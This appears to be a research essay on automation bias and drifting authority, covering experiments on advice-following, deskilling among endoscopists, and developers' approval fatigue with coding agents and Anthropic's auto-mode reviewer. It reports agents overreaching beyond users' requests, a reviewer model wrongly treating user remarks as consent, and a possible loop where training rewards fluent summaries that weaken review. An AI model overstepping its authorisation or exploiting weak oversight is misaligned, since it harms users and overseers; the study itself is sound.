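People sometimes fail to check even when checking is easy. The students in the simulator had reliable gauges on the same screen but did not look at them, because tracking the target kept them busy. Checking does not always help, either. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave people answers from an AI model and let them research the questions online. Afterwards, people were more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. Someone who starts with an answer may look for support for it and find it. In a separate experiment, people judged the model's wrong answers more accurately if they had first read arguments for both possible answers, but their overall accuracy did not improve.

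Experience tends to reduce reliance on AI. The more years the pathologists had worked, the less they moved towards the model's figure, and those who had been confident in their unaided estimates also moved slightly less. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) found a similar pattern across experiments. About nine of the studies it reviewed found automation bias, and four did not. Many of the nine had paid online workers do tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The four that found no bias all tested experts on tasks from their own work, and the few studies that found bias under those conditions found much weaker evidence of it.

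This is an important objection to applying results from online workers to a hospital or a purchasing department. But the survey draws on a handful of studies, and the experts differed from the online workers in motivation and type of task as well as in knowledge. Many of the studies that found bias asked people to predict the future, which is harder than judging what is already in front of them. The pilots who shut down a healthy engine were also experts doing something close to their own work, though in a simulator.

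Horowitz and Kahn, in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, looked at people's experience of AI rather than their knowledge of the task. They found that people with the least experience were slightly more inclined to distrust AI. Those with a little experience were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those with the most. Attitude may matter too. About 1,200 people in the emissions experiment had answered questions about AI a week earlier, and those who were sceptical of it caught more errors. The experiment did not assign these attitudes at random, so the sceptics may simply be more careful people.

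The evidence is mixed on whether time pressure increases reliance on software, as researchers often expect. With ten seconds per image, the pathologists gave the AI model's figure somewhat more weight than they did without a limit. They abandoned a correct judgement for a wrong one 19 times in each condition, but those wrong estimates missed the truth by an average of 28 points under time pressure and 19 points without it. Rosbach and colleagues note that other experiments have found people relying less on automation when they are in a hurry. A person short of time can save effort either by accepting the advice or by ignoring it and keeping their first impression.

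Who takes the blame for an error can also lead people to rely on automation too much or too little. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick found that students made fewer errors with an automated aid when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Mosier and colleagues could not reproduce this by making pilots accountable, although pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. A bonus had no clear effect in the emissions experiment, where half the participants could win 75 pence for being among the most accurate tenth.

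People in organisations also consider which mistakes they would have to explain. If the manager at the pump company rejects the software's choice and the supplier she picks instead delivers late, she has to answer for it, but few people will criticise her for using a poor supplier that the software ranked highest. For a judge, however, following the software can be riskier than overriding it.

### From one session to a lasting shift

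In 2011 Kentucky passed a law that required judges to consider a risk score when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. The score estimated how likely a defendant was to miss court or commit another crime. For defendants with low or moderate scores, the law made release without a money bond the default, but judges could depart from it. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Megan Stevenson used data on more than a million criminal cases to study what happened next.

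At first, judges considerably changed how they set bail, though the share of defendants released rose only a little. The changes faded as the judges returned to their old habits, and a few years later the score had lost much of its influence, although the law still required judges to consider it. A researcher who had studied only the first months would have concluded that the score's influence over the courts was growing.

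Blame may be part of the reason. If a judge releases a defendant who then commits a violent crime, everyone can see the mistake, but hardly anyone notices when a defendant who would have been harmless spends weeks in jail. The score often favoured release, so following it made judges more likely to make the more visible mistake. They may also have learned from experience, because missed court dates and crimes by released defendants both increased after the law took effect. In either case, the judges had their own reasons to take decisions back, and they still had each defendant's case in front of them, unlike the purchasing manager, who no longer had time to read the twelve bids.

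Kentucky shows that a strong effect at the start need not last. It does not establish that influence usually fades, because it is one state, where lawmakers imposed the score on judges who had long experience of deciding without it. Hardly any of the laboratory experiments could have detected such a change. The flight simulator study involved about an hour of flying, the cadets finished in a median of 12 minutes, and the pathologists used the AI model in a single round. A person who follows wrong advice 18% of the time today and at the same rate in five years has a steady weakness, but authority has not drifted further. To find drift, researchers would need to measure the same people repeatedly and see whether the rate rises.

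The emissions experiment provides limited evidence about how trust changes over time. Beck and colleagues made the first three figures all correct for some participants and all wrong for others, expecting this to affect how much they trusted the remaining seven, but found no detectable difference. People apparently do not form a lasting opinion of an adviser from three examples, though they might from hundreds, especially if they learn afterwards which figures were wrong. The participants got no such feedback on the real tables.

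The advice in these experiments was also wrong far more often than most companies would tolerate. The aid in the simulator failed on 12% of events, and the cadets received wrong recommendations about half the time. Researchers need frequent errors to measure how people respond to them, but those errors may make participants more watchful than they would be at work. If so, the experiments understate automation bias when the software is good. In one experiment, for example, recruiters put less effort into checking a better AI model. Errors at work may also be less obvious than a gauge in the red zone. And a person who approves an AI agent's permission prompts all day faces many more requests than most of these participants did.

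Real work also has safeguards that the experiments lacked. A manager can ask a colleague, telephone the foundry or postpone the order, and she may eventually learn from late deliveries that the software was wrong. Laboratory participants usually had to answer at once and alone. They also could not stop using the software or ask for a different version. A principal who can do either keeps some authority, even if she follows most of the recommendations.

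Authority can also drift when nobody is biased. Members of the public in the cadet experiment who could barely tell the aircraft apart had good reason to take advice, and an overworked manager may have equally good reason to sign. An investment fund whose ballots go out automatically is an even clearer example. Nobody there overlooks contradictory evidence or gives the adviser's opinion too much weight, because nobody looks at the ballot. The fund's staff might prove careful and sceptical in an experiment even while the adviser decides most of the fund's votes.

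## Why reliable advisers are checked less, and what that does to skill

A fund that never opens its ballots may have concluded that looking at them is not worth the time. Checking an adviser takes time, and the better the adviser, the fewer mistakes a check will find, so the expected benefit of checking falls. A sensible principal therefore checks a reliable adviser less, and the mistakes that the adviser still makes go uncaught.

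A check is worth making when

error rate × chance of catching the error × cost of the error > cost of the check

Suppose the manager at the pump company spends $40 worth of time comparing the software's choice with the other bids. She catches 60% of the bad choices she checks, and a bad supplier costs the company $2,000. Checking saves money on average if the software is wrong more than 3.3% of the time.

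| Software's error rate | Expected gain from a $40 check | Does she check? | Bad orders that go through, per 1,000 | Losses plus cost of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $120 | Yes | 40 | $120,000 |
| 5% | $60 | Yes | 20 | $80,000 |
| 3% | $36 | No | 30 | $60,000 |
| 1% | $12 | No | 10 | $20,000 |

When the error rate falls from 5% to 3%, she stops checking, and bad orders rise from 20 to 30. The company is still better off, so a rise in uncaught errors does not prove that anyone was careless.

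The calculation rests on averages that can change without her noticing. Better software may eliminate the cheap, obvious mistakes first. If it is still wrong 3% of the time and each error costs $5,000, a check is worth $90 and she should keep checking. Her chance of catching an error also depends on how well she knows foundries. If her skill faded and that chance fell to 30%, checking would pay only when the software was wrong more than 6.7% of the time. At an error rate of 5%, she would then have reason to stop checking even though the software had not improved.

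### When a worse AI can be the better choice

A company that wants its staff to keep thinking could deliberately choose a less reliable AI. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) works out when this makes sense. It replaces the boss's own search in Aghion and Tirole's model with an AI that costs nothing extra to run. The AI finds the best project for the company with probability E. An employee also searches, and with probability e learns what each project is worth.

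If the AI has the final say, the employee is in the same position as the assistant under the manager. His effort pays off only when the AI finds nothing, so he searches until

(1−E)b = g'(e)

Here b is what his favourite project is worth to him, and g'(e) is the marginal cost of his effort. If he has the final say, he picks his favourite whenever he knows it and otherwise accepts the AI's choice. That choice gives him only a share β of what his favourite would, so his condition becomes

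(1−βE)b = g'(e)

The human works harder when he has the final say, because his effort also lets him replace the AI's choice with one he prefers. He works less as the AI improves, whether or not he has the final say.

Suppose the company's best project is worth 1 to it and the employee's favourite is worth 0.9. Let b = 0.8, β = 0.5, and the marginal cost of effort be e.

| Chance that the AI finds the best project | Chance that the employee knows, if the AI decides | Chance that he knows, if he decides | Company's payoff if the AI decides | Company's payoff if he decides |
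|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 0.80 | – | 0.72 |
| 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.42 | 0.95 | 0.93 |

An AI that finds the best project 20% of the time leaves the company worse off than it would be without one, because the employee's lost effort outweighs what the AI adds. At 60% and 80% the AI helps, but the employee should still make the final decision. At 95% his effort hardly matters and the AI should decide. Athey and colleagues add that a company may even gain from an AI biased towards projects the employee dislikes, since he will work harder to avoid them.

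The model is too narrow to support general advice to buy bad software. The company in it has no other way to motivate its employee, such as a bonus. The AI never has aims of its own, and the employee knows exactly how good it is. The harm from a weak AI also depends on how strongly the employee responds. If b were 0.5 instead of 0.8, even the 20% version would help.

### Recruiters with good and bad advice

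In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua ran an early test of the idea with 181 professional recruiters, who each reviewed 44 résumés for a software job and judged only mathematical ability. The résumés described real people who had taken a mathematics test in an international survey, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answers. Some recruiters had no AI. The others received recommendations from an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or practically always, and they knew how accurate their AI was. The results cover the last 32 résumés and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

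| Recruiter's AI | Correct decisions | Seconds per résumé |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 20 |
| Right 75% of the time | 75.4% | 30 |
| Right 85% of the time | 74.4% | 19 |
| Practically always right | 84.8% | 19 |

Recruiters with the weaker AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each résumé than those with the better one, a difference far too large to be chance. The one-point gap in accuracy could easily be luck (p = 0.52). Dell'Acqua found a clearer gap only after combining each decision with the recruiter's stated confidence into a single ten-point scale, on which recruiters with the weaker AI scored 0.2 higher (p = 0.06). That advantage came from very experienced recruiters, while less experienced ones did slightly better with the better AI.

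Recruiters with the better AI were right in 74% of cases, but would have been right in 85% if they had always followed it. More than 10 of their 26 percentage points of error must therefore have come from overruling correct advice. They also spent almost as long on each résumé as recruiters who had no AI. Both findings count against the paper's title, which suggests that recruiters trusted the better AI too much. The experiment is good evidence that people work harder when they know their adviser is weak, but it hardly shows that the better AI led to worse decisions.

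### Choosing which cases to hand over

If people add little in cases where an AI is nearly certain, a company could stop asking them about those cases. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025, revised August 2026) looked for the best way to divide the work. They had 1,501 Americans judge whether factual statements were true, with an AI's estimate of the probability beside each one. The AI, GPT-4o, had no internet access, but the participants could look things up. The researchers had adjusted the estimates so that, for example, about 70% of the statements with an estimate of 70% were true.

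When the AI's estimate was 50%, people were right 62% of the time, so their own judgement added something. When it was below 33% or above 69%, they did worse than the AI alone because they did not follow it enough, mainly out of overconfidence in their own judgement. The radiologists in the earlier X-ray experiment had mostly undervalued the AI instead. About 2,000 other people then tested several arrangements.

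| Arrangement | Correct |
|---|---|
| People decide without AI | 68.9% |
| People decide and see every AI estimate | 72.3% |
| AI decides everything | 73.3% |
| AI decides where it is confident, people decide the rest unaided | 74.7% |
| AI decides where it is confident, people decide the rest and see its estimates | 74.9% |

Dividing the cases between people and the AI mattered more than helping people with the ones they kept. People spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when its estimate was 50%. But this barely affected the quality of their own judgement, and more precise estimates helped them more than the lost effort hurt. In this task, a company would gain nothing by making the AI's advice less precise to keep people alert. This goes against the conclusions of both Athey and colleagues and Dell'Acqua. One possible reason is that the participants earned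 a bonus for each correct answer and had no preferred answer of their own, unlike the employee in the model.

Agarwal and colleagues also estimated what would change with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model from mid-2026, connected to the web. The model alone was right 86.4% of the time. The best division of work between people and the model would raise this only to 86.7%, with people deciding 14% of the statements instead of the earlier 45%. If people made every decision with the model's help, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. The researchers assumed that people would respond to the new model's estimates as they did to the old one's. The model may be more accurate than its score indicates, because in 12 of the 20 disagreements examined, the database's answer was wrong or ambiguous.

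A company that leaves cases to the AI when the AI is confident accepts that nobody will see the errors in those cases. Of the statements that the AI rates 75% likely to be true, it will wrongly pass a quarter. The cut-offs for handing over a case make sense only while the AI's estimates are accurate, so someone has to keep checking a sample of them against the truth. The median participant in the first round finished in 44 minutes, which is too short to show whether people who hand over most of their cases stay able to do this checking.

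### The irony of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge raised this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) restates the central irony that the more an automated system can do, the more its operator loses skill and awareness of the situation. The operator is then least prepared when the system needs help.

Skill and awareness can be lost separately. A purchasing manager who has not compared foundries for two years may no longer be able to tell whether a quote for a casting is realistic. Or she may still have that skill but not know that the cheapest foundry has changed owners and lost its best engineers. A few days of reading could restore her awareness, but skill takes longer to rebuild.

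The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) applies the point to a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts that an AI drafted. It raises the question of when such a lawyer loses the feel for what a contract has left out, but it has no measurements. Few professions have any, and the best come from doctors who look for growths in the bowel.

### What happened to the endoscopists

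In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The share of examinations in which a doctor finds at least one adenoma is a standard measure of performance, and patients whose doctors have a higher rate are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. AI tools can now mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination.

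*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after four Polish clinics introduced an AI tool in late 2021. The clinics then used the tool on some days and not on others. The same 19 doctors, who had each already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, performed the examinations in both periods. Their detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for the patients' age and sex made little difference.

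*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, searched for direct evidence that clinicians lose skill through using AI and found it only in this study. But Poland suspended its national screening programme during those months, on 1 January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, and the workload and the mix of patients may both have affected the results. The clinics with the highest initial rates had the largest falls, which can happen by chance if those rates were unusually high. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change.

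Doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved unaided before the tool arrived, even though such tools had raised detection by about 8 percentage points in earlier trials. Something that affected all the examinations, such as the heavier workload, could explain this. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that the earlier trials exaggerated the benefit of AI, because the doctors in them may have performed worse than usual when the tool was off.

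Even if AI caused the whole fall, "deskilling" may be the wrong word. These doctors had 28 years of experience on average, and three months is a short time to lose a skill. They may have paid less attention without the tool because they had grown used to its help on other days. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused.

A Norwegian trial helps to separate these explanations because it also tracked doctors after they stopped using an AI tool. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after the period with AI, and counted those in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

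| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with more than 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The tool helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither group differed significantly from where it had started, so the doctors had apparently neither lost skill nor learned anything lasting from the AI. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect in Poland disappears once doctors stop using the tool. They also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which unaided detection rates did not fall after a clinic introduced AI.

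Neither result rules out a loss of skill. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, a fall of about 5 points, nearly as large as the Polish one, is within the statistical uncertainty. The less experienced doctors gained more than a year of practice during the trial, which could have hidden any harm from the AI, and some did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase. Doctors in the Japanese study may also have improved for other reasons over three years.

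On balance, the colonoscopy evidence suggests reduced attention more than lost skill. That makes authority drift look somewhat easier to reverse, because a principal who has merely stopped paying attention can start again. But colonoscopy is a mild test of skill loss, since the doctors still guided the camera and inspected the bowel themselves, with or without AI. A purchasing manager who signs finished orders does none of the work she is supposed to judge, so she may lose more skill.

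### Does overseeing weaken the overseer?

People who supervise AI agents are closer to the manager's position than to the doctors'. An agent plans and carries out a long series of steps, often faster than anyone can follow, and its user approves some of them. Mitchell and colleagues argue that this arrangement weakens the skills it relies on, or in their words, "oversight degrades the overseer". Users who no longer do the work lose practice at it, so they find it harder to judge the next plan and fall back on shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on experienced programmers who assumed that an agent would follow its plan, and that code was correct because it had passed its tests.

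They also describe how the problem could reinforce itself. Developers often use people's approval to train and evaluate their systems, and a tired user tends to approve whatever sounds fluent and confident. If developers treat those approvals as signs of success, training will favour smooth, easily skimmed summaries, which make the next review weaker still. In terms of the earlier calculation, the system would then reduce the reviewer's chance of catching an error as well as the number of errors. Its error rate might seem to fall only because people were noticing fewer of its mistakes.

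No one has yet observed the whole loop, which Mitchell and colleagues describe as potential. The evidence for its parts is uneven. People's accounts of struggling to stay attentive are plausible but don't measure their skill. A study that recorded weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with an AI model did not test whether they could review an agent's work. The slogan also names oversight as the cause of harm that seems to come mostly from giving up the work itself. An overseer who still did some of the work by hand might lose very little skill, as the colonoscopy results suggest.

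Users may not learn how far to trust agents as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the two differ because an agent takes actions for the user to authorise, while a search engine returns pages for the user to judge. They add that agents are changing too quickly for people to adjust. The speed of change seems the stronger reason, since a programmer who has learned to spot one version's typical mistakes may look for the wrong ones in the next.

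### If the system is better, does lost skill matter?

Once an automated adviser is more accurate than people, their loss of skill doesn't matter if only average accuracy counts. With GPT-5.6 Sol, people would add at most 0.3 percentage points to fact-checking accuracy, and would lower it by more than 3 points if they made every decision. If purchasing software becomes that good, a company that pays its manager to stay skilled at choosing foundries seems to be paying for worse choices. But the company also needs people who can notice when the system fails, change what it is set to do and replace it.

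A person can help detect a system's failure even if she is less accurate than the system. Suppose the software classifies foundries as acceptable or not and is right 98% of the time, while the manager is right 85% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, she will disagree with it about 16 times in 100, and she would be foolish to overrule it each time. But if a faulty update then lowers the software's accuracy to 70%, they will disagree about 36 times in 100, and that increase can alert her to the failure.

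| Manager's own accuracy | Disagreements per 100 before the faulty update | Disagreements per 100 after it |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 16 | 36 |
| 55% | 45 | 48 |

If she is 85% accurate, her disagreements with the software more than double, so the company can see that something has changed, even though she was less accurate than the software. If she is only 55% accurate, her disagreements hardly increase, and she could not have raised the alarm.

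A company could also discover errors without skilled people. Late deliveries would eventually expose bad purchasing, and a second AI model could check the first. But results can take years to appear, as when a missed adenoma becomes a cancer, and a second model may make the same mistakes as the first. The company may also not need every reviewer to be skilled, since a few people who still judge a sample of cases independently could be enough to notice a fall in accuracy.

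Accuracy is also measured against a target, which someone has to choose. Dell'Acqua's better AI was right 85% of the time about which applicants would score well in mathematics. That figure doesn't show whether people who score well in mathematics make good software engineers, which recruiters learn by watching the people they hire. Similarly, software may still be excellent at finding the cheapest acceptable foundry long after a fire or a war has made it wiser to pay more for a second source. A manager who no longer knows the trade could announce a new goal, but she would struggle to turn it into criteria the software can apply, or to judge whether the software's choices served the goal she meant.

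Replacing a supplier takes similar skill. When the software vendor raises its price, the pump company can credibly threaten to leave only if someone there can compare rival products on real bids and keep purchasing going during the switch. Otherwise, the vendor can charge more and the company has to accept whatever changes the vendor makes to the scoring, even though the software may still choose better foundries than any employee would.

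Some lost skills don't matter. Few companies suffer because their accountants have become slow at long division, since the goal of a division never changes, anyone can check the answer on another calculator, and dozens of firms make calculators. These conditions hold less well for choosing a supplier, reading a scan or hiring an engineer.

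## Habitual approval and standing permissions in AI agents

Developers who use AI coding agents may have to decide dozens or hundreds of times a day whether to check an intermediary's work. A coding agent is an AI model that can read files, edit code and run commands on the developer's computer. A wrong command can delete work or send confidential data to outsiders, so the agent stops before many of its actions and waits for permission, which the developer can give with one keystroke. The companies that make these agents can count the approvals and refusals, which gives an unusually detailed record of how control shifts from developers to agents.

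### From a prompt to a default

Much of the data concerns Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's documentation shows a typical prompt for permission to run a project's tests. The developer sees a short description, the exact command and four options: approve the command once, approve it and stop further prompts about similar commands, approve it and let software review later actions, or refuse. Two of the three approval options also reduce future prompts.

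A developer who chooses "don't ask again" while looking at one command creates a standing permission, which approves a whole class of future actions before anyone has seen them. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), which compares ways of approving agents' actions, warns that such permissions, though they reduce fatigue, "silently widen the trusted surface".

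Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that follows many requests, most of them harmless. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 34% said they had become less careful over time and 21% said they approved requests by default. One interviewee said they had worried about permissions at first, but the requests were all alike, and "after that, I stopped caring". Another complained that having to click every ten seconds defeated the purpose of a fast tool.

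Many prompts also give the developer too little information to judge the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 incident reports and finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files, so a person could read it in full and still not know what it authorised. Incident reports leave out the times when permissive settings did no harm, so these figures don't measure how risky the settings are.

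Some users then write a broader rule. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule for shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. Five per cent allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules that Anthropic considers nearly as broad. The share of users with such a rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. About 62% had either bypassed the prompts altogether or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks off.

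In March 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews the agent's actions instead of the developer. At first it was available only on Team plans and required an administrator's approval, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026). On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, and in October Anthropic announced the same change for most of its other apps. Users who had already set a different default kept it, though some were asked once whether they wanted to switch. Everyone else got a notice and had to act only if they wanted the approval prompts back.

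### What a 97% approval rate means

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% that Anthropic reported in March in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026). Anthropic takes the higher figure as a sign that many people click without reading, but acknowledges that most of the commands are probably safe. Careful review could also produce a rate this high, because if one command in 100 deserved refusal, a developer who judged every prompt correctly would approve 99%. The increase since March is also hard to interpret, since agents may have proposed fewer bad commands or people may have paid less attention.

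The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work, so they don't approve everything. But a plan gives a developer more to disagree with than a command does, and rejecting a plan may only mean asking for a revision. The gap between 3% and 39% could exist even if people read commands and plans with equal care.

To test whether people read permission prompts, researchers have to include a request that should be refused, a technique known as a seeded error. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid professional testers, who were hired through a research vendor and knew only that they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous could run, even if the tester approved the prompt. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused, while Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937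 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

| | Reviewer blocked the command | Reviewer allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

A rule that both had to approve would therefore have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the software stopped alone.

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. By the earlier calculation of when checking is worthwhile, such a fall would give people a reason to check less. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Unless Anthropic chose at random when each tester saw it, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

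The low overall rate has other possible explanations. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, on code they didn't own and would never have to repair, so they might reasonably have assumed that nothing could go wrong or that refusing would only delay the task. Anthropic was also testing its own product shortly before making it the default. The 89% covers only dangerous commands, so software that blocked everything would score 100%.

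In Anthropic's earlier tests in March, the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's own staff. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. Anthropic wrote at the time that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for people who approve every action carefully.

The company has since examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged between May and June. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This fits the tester study, but developers had chosen their own mode and may have done different work in each. An AI model also graded the harm.

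People can do much better than 13.6%. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the user's request, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these. They had advantages that a developer halfway through a task lacks: plain descriptions, few prompts, nothing else to do, and overreach in more than a third of the actions. The testers' 13.6% may therefore be closer to ordinary work, at least late in a session.

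Yan also had some participants set standing rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, with a choice of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" 81% of the time. This group blocked about 20 percentage points less of the overreach than the group that reviewed every action. Its "allow" rules were not the main reason, because participants were asked about and approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went through. This counts against the idea that people give away control mainly by writing careless rules. Some of the difference between the groups could be due to chance or recruitment, since Yan added people to this group later without random assignment. Not every approval is a mistake, either, as a user may be glad of $12 travel insurance that she never requested.

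### Control given up or moved

These figures could mean that developers have stopped supervising their agents, or that they now supervise plans and exceptions instead of single commands. Under Fama and Jensen's division of a decision into steps, a developer who supervises plans still ratifies them and has delegated only their implementation, much as the purchasing manager at the pump company never placed the orders herself.

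Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) supports the second interpretation. New users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from about 5% of turns to about 9%, where a turn is the agent's work between a user's message and its next stop. Anthropic concludes that experienced users "aren't necessarily abnegating oversight", because people who had lost interest would be unlikely to interrupt more often.

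The increase in interruptions is weaker evidence than it looks. A developer who sees no prompts can only object by interrupting, so some interruptions replace refusals. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). None of the five most common reasons was clearly about stopping a dangerous action. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input. Experienced users are also unusual. The data on automatic approval covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. People who disliked handing over control may have stopped using the tool long before that.

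Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) provides better support by measuring who makes which decisions. An AI model reviewed about 400,000 sessions, listed the meaningful decisions in each and attributed them to the user or the agent. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counted as finished, but only about 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. This matches the high rejection rate for plans, although the percentages depend on which decisions the model classified as meaningful.

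For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The developers described four kinds of supervision. They set limits beforehand, for instance by listing things the agent must never delete. They drafted plans with the agent and broke large tasks into small ones. They could watch it work, but rarely did. They also reviewed the result, which they discussed most.

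The developers had shifted their effort to the beginning and end of the task, which left some blind spots in between. Some trusted the agent to follow its plan and the tests to reveal any errors. One looked only at the plan and the outcome and said, "I don't care what it does in between." These shortcuts save a great deal of time as long as the agent follows its plan and the tests are good, but they would miss a side effect that appears in neither the plan nor the tests, such as a deleted backup. Another developer, however, read and approved every line of serious software. The tasks were small, which made it easier to skip watching the agent, and agents have since taken on much longer ones.

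A larger survey, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), allows a more direct comparison. It covered 203 developers in August and September 2026. About 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when necessary. That sounds like more supervision than Dhanorkar and colleagues heard about, though a quick glance may count as watching. Their main reasons for intervening were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a poor approach (54%) or changed more than they had requested (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command.

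Wu and colleagues then checked whether developers who were careful about code were also careful about actions. Of those who closely reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. This difference could easily be due to chance. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy examined requests less closely and did not compensate with more safeguards. Only 20% of all the developers kept or checked a log of what the agent had done.

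Knowing the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Among those who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. Heavy users probably hear of more problems and face more prompts, but a gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The data are self-reported, and people may not notice how little they read.

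Both interpretations therefore seem partly right, for different decisions. Developers still largely control what the agent builds, because they argue over the plan and many of them read the code. They have much less control over what it does to their files, accounts and data while building it. An agent that reads a file of passwords while fixing a bug may leave no trace of having done so in the finished code, so even an excellent code reviewer wouldn't find out.

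Supervising by exception also works only if the person reads the exceptions. In another part of Yan's experiment, an AI model allowed eight of the 18 actions automatically and passed the other ten to a person, including all seven that overstepped the request. People still approved 46% of the overreaching actions, compared with 40% in the group that saw every action. Removing nearly half of the prompts did not make people stricter about the rest.

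### Whose rules the reviewer applies

In auto mode, the agent can read files and edit those inside the project without review. Most other actions, including most shell commands, go to the second model, which allows or blocks them. Anthropic wrote the second model's instructions and left parts of them open to change.

| Question | Who settles it |
|---|---|
| Does auto mode run at all? | Anthropic sets the default, a developer can change it, and an administrator can turn the mode off for everyone |
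| Which outside services are trusted? | The developer or administrator; at first the model trusts only the current project |
| What kinds of action are too dangerous? | Anthropic supplies more than twenty rules, which customers can edit |
| What counts as the user's consent? | Anthropic, in a part of the instructions that is the same for everyone |
| Does this particular action break the rules? | The reviewing model |

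The user keeps the formal authority. According to Anthropic's documentation, users can write rules that block an action or require an approval prompt, and these rules apply before the model reviews anything. But few people write rules for cases they haven't imagined. For ordinary commands, the reviewing model has the real authority, and it follows instructions that most users have probably never read.

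The row on consent deserves the most attention because the model decides whether the user has authorised an action as well as whether the action is dangerous. If someone asks an agent to "clean up old branches" (old versions of the code), the model must judge whether that includes the copies on a shared server. Under Anthropic's rules, the model should assume it does not. When Anthropic examined the dangerous actions the model had let through, it found that in most cases the model had recognised the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission, and so had decided on the user's behalf that the action was authorised.

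Anthropic also disregards some permissions that users did give. It suspends their broadest standing rules while auto mode is on, because those rules would let commands skip the review, and restores them when the user leaves the mode. One justification is Salerno and colleagues' argument that repeated approval may reflect tiredness or a deadline instead of a lasting preference. But suspending the rules means the vendor decides which of its customers' past decisions still apply.

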